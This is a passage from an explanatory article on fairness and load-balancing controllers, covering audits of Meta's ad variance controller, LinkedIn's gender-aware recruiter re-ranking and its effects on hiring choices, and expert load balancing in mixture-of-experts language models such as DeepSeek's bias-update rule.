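| Maximize clicks: spending | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Maximize clicks: impressions | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Maximize useful visits: impressions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Splitting the budget balanced spending better than it balanced impressions. Women cost more to reach, so equal spending still bought more impressions for men. The campaigns with unknown users also did less to correct the click-maximizing ads than the paper's summary suggests. Men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

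The campaigns for men only and women only had the highest cost per 1,000 impressions, and the original ads had the lowest. Including unknown users lowered the cost, but not to that of the original ads. Splitting a budget may therefore be cheaper than Meta's controller, but it costs more than making no correction. The two studies used different platforms and kinds of ad, and the Google campaigns ran at different times, so the sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable.

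Missing labels also affect Meta's own measure, because the formula for gender variance leaves out impressions for users of unknown gender. Suppose an ad has 450 impressions for men, 450 for women and 100 for people whose gender Meta doesn't know. If the system stopped showing the ad to the last group, the ad's gender variance would not change.

Wrong labels can hide a gap as well. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied audits that have to infer people's demographics. The later audit of Meta cites that work for the warning that ignoring errors in the inferences can make disparities look smaller than they are. A simple case with two groups shows how. Let e be the share of each group that gets the wrong label, and suppose the errors are unrelated to who sees the ad. Then

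$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

With 10 percent of labels wrong, a true gap of 12 percent is measured as 9.6 percent and passes the 10 percent threshold. Privacy noise usually makes the gap Meta measures larger, so the combined error could make it either too small or too large. Meta hasn't published how much noise it adds or how often. Imana and colleagues point out that this would let Meta blame noise for any mismatch between an outside test and its own figures.

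### Upturn's standards and Meta's silence

Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, also based a set of minimum standards on the audit. Ebadolahi wrote them with feedback from two of the audit's researchers, so the document doesn't independently confirm the audit's findings. Ebadolahi concludes that the controller falls short on reach, coverage, levelling down, cost and transparency.

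Some of its criticisms go beyond what the experiment tested. The controller leaves out ads for education and health care, and it doesn't address discrimination by disability or national origin. Ebadolahi also wants platforms to ask people which housing and job ads they want to see, instead of predicting what they will click on. Imana and colleagues raise the similar idea of letting users turn off these predictions for such ads. Neither proposal has been tested in an experiment on Meta, so their effect on who sees housing ads is unknown.

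Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. It could answer the question about cost better than outsiders can, because its engineers have already run a randomized test of the controller on real ads, but the published results cover only variance. Data on how many people were reached and how much advertisers spent would show whether the audit's result also holds for real housing ads over a longer period.

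## Recruiter search and expert load balancing

LinkedIn tested a fairness limit on its recruiter search and, unlike Meta, published the effect on business measures as well as on representation. The system's engineers, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, report in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) that LinkedIn then extended the limit to all Recruiter users worldwide.

### A representative list at every length

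When a recruiter enters search criteria, LinkedIn finds the members who match, and trained models rank them by the likelihood of a successful hire. A separate program then re-ranks the results by gender. It counts everyone who meets the criteria as qualified. If a share p of the qualified candidates are women, then for every k the top k results must satisfy

$$\lfloor pk \rfloor \;\le\; \text{number of women in the top } k \;\le\; \lceil pk \rceil$$

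The brackets mean rounding down on the left and up on the right. The same rule applies to men.

The program fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose 40 percent of the qualified candidates are women. The best men score 95, 93, 91, 90 and 88, and the best women score 86, 85 and 82. By score alone, the top six would include one woman, in sixth place. The program chooses as follows:

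| Position k | Women allowed in the top k | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | Man, 93 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | Woman, 86 | The minimum rises to 1 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | Man, 91 | Highest score |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 85 | The minimum rises to 2 |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | Man, 90 | Highest score |

Women now have two of the six places. But because the men's scores are higher throughout, each woman appears as late as the minimum allows. If recruiters' attention falls with position as in the FairCo simulations, the two women get 27 percent of it. In a longer list, their share of attention would come closer to 40 percent.

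The target also depends on the recruiter's criteria, so a criterion that screens out many women lowers the share of women the list has to show.

### What the online test measured

In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked results to a random half of the recruiters. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender at every length rose from 33 to 95 percent. Geyik and colleagues also found that, in the top 100 results, the worse-represented gender typically had about 77 percent of its target share without re-ranking and 99 percent with it.

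The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1 percent, which is within the range of chance. Since LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, this is good evidence that re-ranking changed the lists without making the product less useful to recruiters.

However, the published message counts combine both genders, so they don't show whether recruiters messaged more women. If recruiters used to send 30 of every 100 messages to women, they could now send 40, or skip the additional women and still send 30, and the total would be 100 either way. The test also didn't cover interviews or hires, and LinkedIn doesn't appear to have published any later study that does.

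### From rankings to hiring decisions

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how LinkedIn's algorithm affects people's choices. They asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers on a mock-up of TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. Each participant picked four of ten candidates for each of three jobs: shopping, event staffing and help with moving. Each list had seven men and three women. In one list, TaskRabbit's scores put the women in the last three places. With the study's target of 42 percent women, the algorithm moves them to third, fifth and eighth.

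Re-ranking generally led participants to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group. It helped more when those candidates had profiles similar to the others, and less in jobs for which participants had a persistent preference for one gender. Some participants knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and made up for it in another, so an employer's overall balance could look fair while each job went mainly to one gender. The study shows that a better position can lead to more selections, but participants were not making real hires. The researchers also picked lists with few women near the top, which gave re-ranking more room to help.

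Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, measured the gender balance of the candidates that real recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted on Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Their data covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The portal's automatic recommendations were less balanced than the recruiters' own searches. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

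The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, so differences between vacancies may explain part of this result. The study didn't test a re-ranking rule. It shows that a platform can measure balance up to the first contact, but Jobindex itself doesn't know which of these candidates the employers hired.

### Fair shares for experts

Many large language models contain a similar controller, which balances work across parts of the network. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers have dozens or hundreds of sub-networks called experts. A trained *router* scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word), and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

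Without a limit, routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens learns faster, so the router sends it still more. Uneven loads also waste computing time, because engineers spread the experts over many chips and the other chips wait for the busiest one. If T tokens each use K of E experts, an expert's fair share is TK/E tokens.

The older way to enforce this is a penalty in training. To compute it, the program multiplies each expert's load (relative to the fair share) by its average router score, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by a constant α. Training then lowers the scores of busy experts, but this conflicts with the aim of predicting text well. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that a small α left the loads uneven and a large one made predictions noticeably worse.

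*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) explains why the penalty never quite balances the loads. The penalty acts like the proportional term of a PID controller. If using some experts more than others improves predictions, the penalty can counteract this only while some imbalance remains.

### Three updates of the bias

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses a different method, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Each expert has a *bias*, b, and the router picks the experts with the highest sum of score and bias. After each batch of training text, a simple program updates every bias:

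$$b \leftarrow b + u \cdot \text{sign}(\text{target load} - \text{actual load})$$

The balancing rule lowers an overloaded expert's bias by u and raises an underused expert's bias by u. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, and the rule adds no gradient to the router's own weights.

Suppose two experts, A and B, share ten tokens, each token goes to one expert, and the same ten tokens return in every batch. A's score minus B's is 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.17, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, −0.10 and −0.20. The target is five tokens each. With u = 0.05, each update changes the difference between the two biases by 0.10:

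| Updates so far | Bias of A | Bias of B | Tokens to A | Tokens to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 6 | 4 |

From then on, the loads alternate between 6 and 4. With u = 0.025, A's load falls from 8 to 7, then 6, then 5, and the biases stop changing. Like Meta's ad controller, the rule uses only the sign of the error, so it tends to oscillate around the target. But the biases accumulate, so with small enough steps they can settle close to the values that balance the loads.

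### Balance, quality and step size

Wang and colleagues compared the bias with a penalty they had set to a reasonable compromise. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert was 72 percent above its fair share with the penalty and 4 percent above it with the bias. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 52 and 4 percent. The bias also lowered *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

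The step size mattered, as in the example. With u = 0.0001 the loads were poorly balanced early in training, and with u = 0.01 the biases fluctuated later, so the team chose 0.001. Making each step proportional to the error improved balance slightly but didn't improve perplexity.

Hou and Yurtsever found a larger benefit from proportional steps when they abruptly switched the training text of a model with 64 experts per layer from books to computer code. Near the end of training, the busiest expert was 127 percent above its fair share with the penalty, 80 percent with DeepSeek's rule and 40 percent with proportional steps. Perplexity was nearly the same for all three.

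*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most recent open mixture-of-experts models have adopted the bias, some with a small penalty as well. But the developers of Kimi K3 report that a fixed step adapts slowly or oscillates, so they replaced it with biases calculated from the previous batch's scores.

Soon after Hernanz's own small models began training with Muon, a newer training algorithm, the busiest expert in the first such layer averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens. The router's inputs had become so similar that nearly all tokens favoured the same experts, and the bias needed hundreds of updates to compensate. Quadrupling the bias's step size removed most of the overload.

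Wang and colleagues averaged the overload over all layers, which can hide an overload in a single layer. Hernanz cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, where the busiest expert in the first layer with experts reached about 12 times its fair share, compared with near 1.2 times in the median layer.

### Balance within a batch or across batches

The results also depend on which tokens the program counts together. Suppose a text has 100 tokens of code and 100 of prose. If the limit applies to all 200 tokens together, expert A can take all the code and expert B all the prose, and each has its fair share. If the limit applies to code and prose separately, each expert has to take 50 tokens of each kind.

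More generally, let $f_{i,m}$ be expert i's share of the work on text of kind m, and let $w_m$ be the fraction of all tokens that are of that kind. Balance over all the text requires

$$\sum_m w_m f_{i,m} = \frac{1}{E} \quad \text{for every expert } i$$

while balance within each kind requires $f_{i,m} = 1/E$ for every i and m. With M kinds of text, the first requirement leaves (M − 1)(E − 1) of these shares free to vary. For seven kinds and 64 experts, that is 378. The second requirement leaves none, although the router can still choose which code tokens go to which expert.

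Large training runs had imposed something close to the second requirement, largely as a side effect of how engineers divide the work among chips. Each chip processes a few passages at a time, often all of one kind, and standard software calculated the penalty on each chip separately. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, instead had the chips share their counts, so that the penalty applied to a whole batch of 512 passages. The table gives the perplexity of a model with 3.4 billion parameters:

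| Passages counted together | Penalty | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.17 | 8.52 |
| 512 | 8.04 | 8.08 |

In a model with 15 billion parameters, counting over 512 passages instead of 16 also raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 48 to 54 percent. The experts became more specialized too. The router used them in similar proportions for literature, code and mathematics when batches were small, but with large batches it clearly used some experts more than others for some kinds of text.

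A larger sample also gives a less noisy count, so Qiu and colleagues tested whether the lower noise explained the improvement. They calculated the penalty from as few tokens as before but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.04 again, so the benefit came from the variety of the text. Weakening the small-batch penalty helped less, lowering perplexity only to 8.15 at best.

In a longer run of 100,000 steps, switching to the large batch after 10,000 steps brought just over half of the improvement, and switching halfway through brought a third. Routing settles early, so removing a distorting limit later doesn't fully undo its effects.

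These results also affect how we should read DeepSeek's first comparison, because the penalty that Wang and colleagues describe applies to each passage separately, while their bias responds to a whole batch. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a fairer test, using another measure of prediction error. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the error was 2.258 with a penalty on each passage, and 2.253 with either the bias or a penalty on the whole batch. Much of the bias method's advantage in quality may have come from averaging over the whole batch.

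Using a whole batch does not help if all its text is of one kind. Hou and Yurtsever measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text, on a scale where 0 means nothing. On mixed text, the figure was 0.145 with DeepSeek's balancing rule and 0.146 without balancing. After further training on code alone, it was 0.077 with the rule and 0.143 without.

When they switched the biases off, the figure recovered to 0.125 and perplexity fell by 1 to 3 percent, but the busiest expert's load on code rose from 1.5 to 5.6 times its fair share. The router had never learned to spread code evenly, and the controller had been correcting its assignments. A safety filter can similarly keep correcting a policy that never learns to propose safe actions.

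### When a wide average hides too much

Averaging across searches would defeat the purpose of LinkedIn's rule. Suppose women make up 80 percent of the qualified candidates in a search for nurses and 20 percent in a search for engineers, and each search shows 100 people. If the limit applied to both searches together, LinkedIn could show 100 female nurses and 100 male engineers, and half the people shown would still be women. Because the rule applies to each search, the engineering list has to include about 20 women. A mixture-of-experts model benefits when an expert specializes in code, but a list of engineers should not leave out qualified women just because the nursing list includes many.

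Averages over time can also hide an imbalance. When Hou and Yurtsever made the proportional steps far too large, every token in a batch had the same expert among its eight, which gave that expert eight times its fair share. The overloaded expert kept changing, so over 2,000 steps no expert's average load fell below a quarter of its fair share. All the experts got training, but at every step most of the chips would have had to wait for the busiest chip.

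In models that process both images and text, an expert's imbalance on image tokens can cancel its imbalance on text tokens. Suppose expert A takes 70 percent of image tokens and 30 percent of text tokens, and expert B takes the rest. With equal numbers of image and text tokens, each expert has half of the load. If a user sends larger images, so that 90 percent of the tokens are image tokens, A's share rises to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent, although the router hasn't changed.

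In *Relax Within, Balance Across*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the image resolution in tests of a model with four experts per layer. The spread of the experts' loads varied more than fivefold and reached 35 percent of the fair share. They then trained the model with separate penalties for image and text tokens, but let individual images favour particular experts. The spread stayed below 12 percent, and average accuracy was about the same. Text and images needed separate limits because their proportions change in use, but a separate limit for every image would have restricted the router for little benefit.

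Engineers can also combine a wide limit with a weak narrow one. In the largest model that Qiu and colleagues trained, counting over many passages slowed training by 5.8 percent, mainly because the loads within each small batch were less even. Adding the small-batch penalty back at 1 percent of the main penalty's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and kept most of the improvement in perplexity. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses a similar combination. The bias balances the overall load, and a slight penalty prevents extreme imbalance within any one passage.
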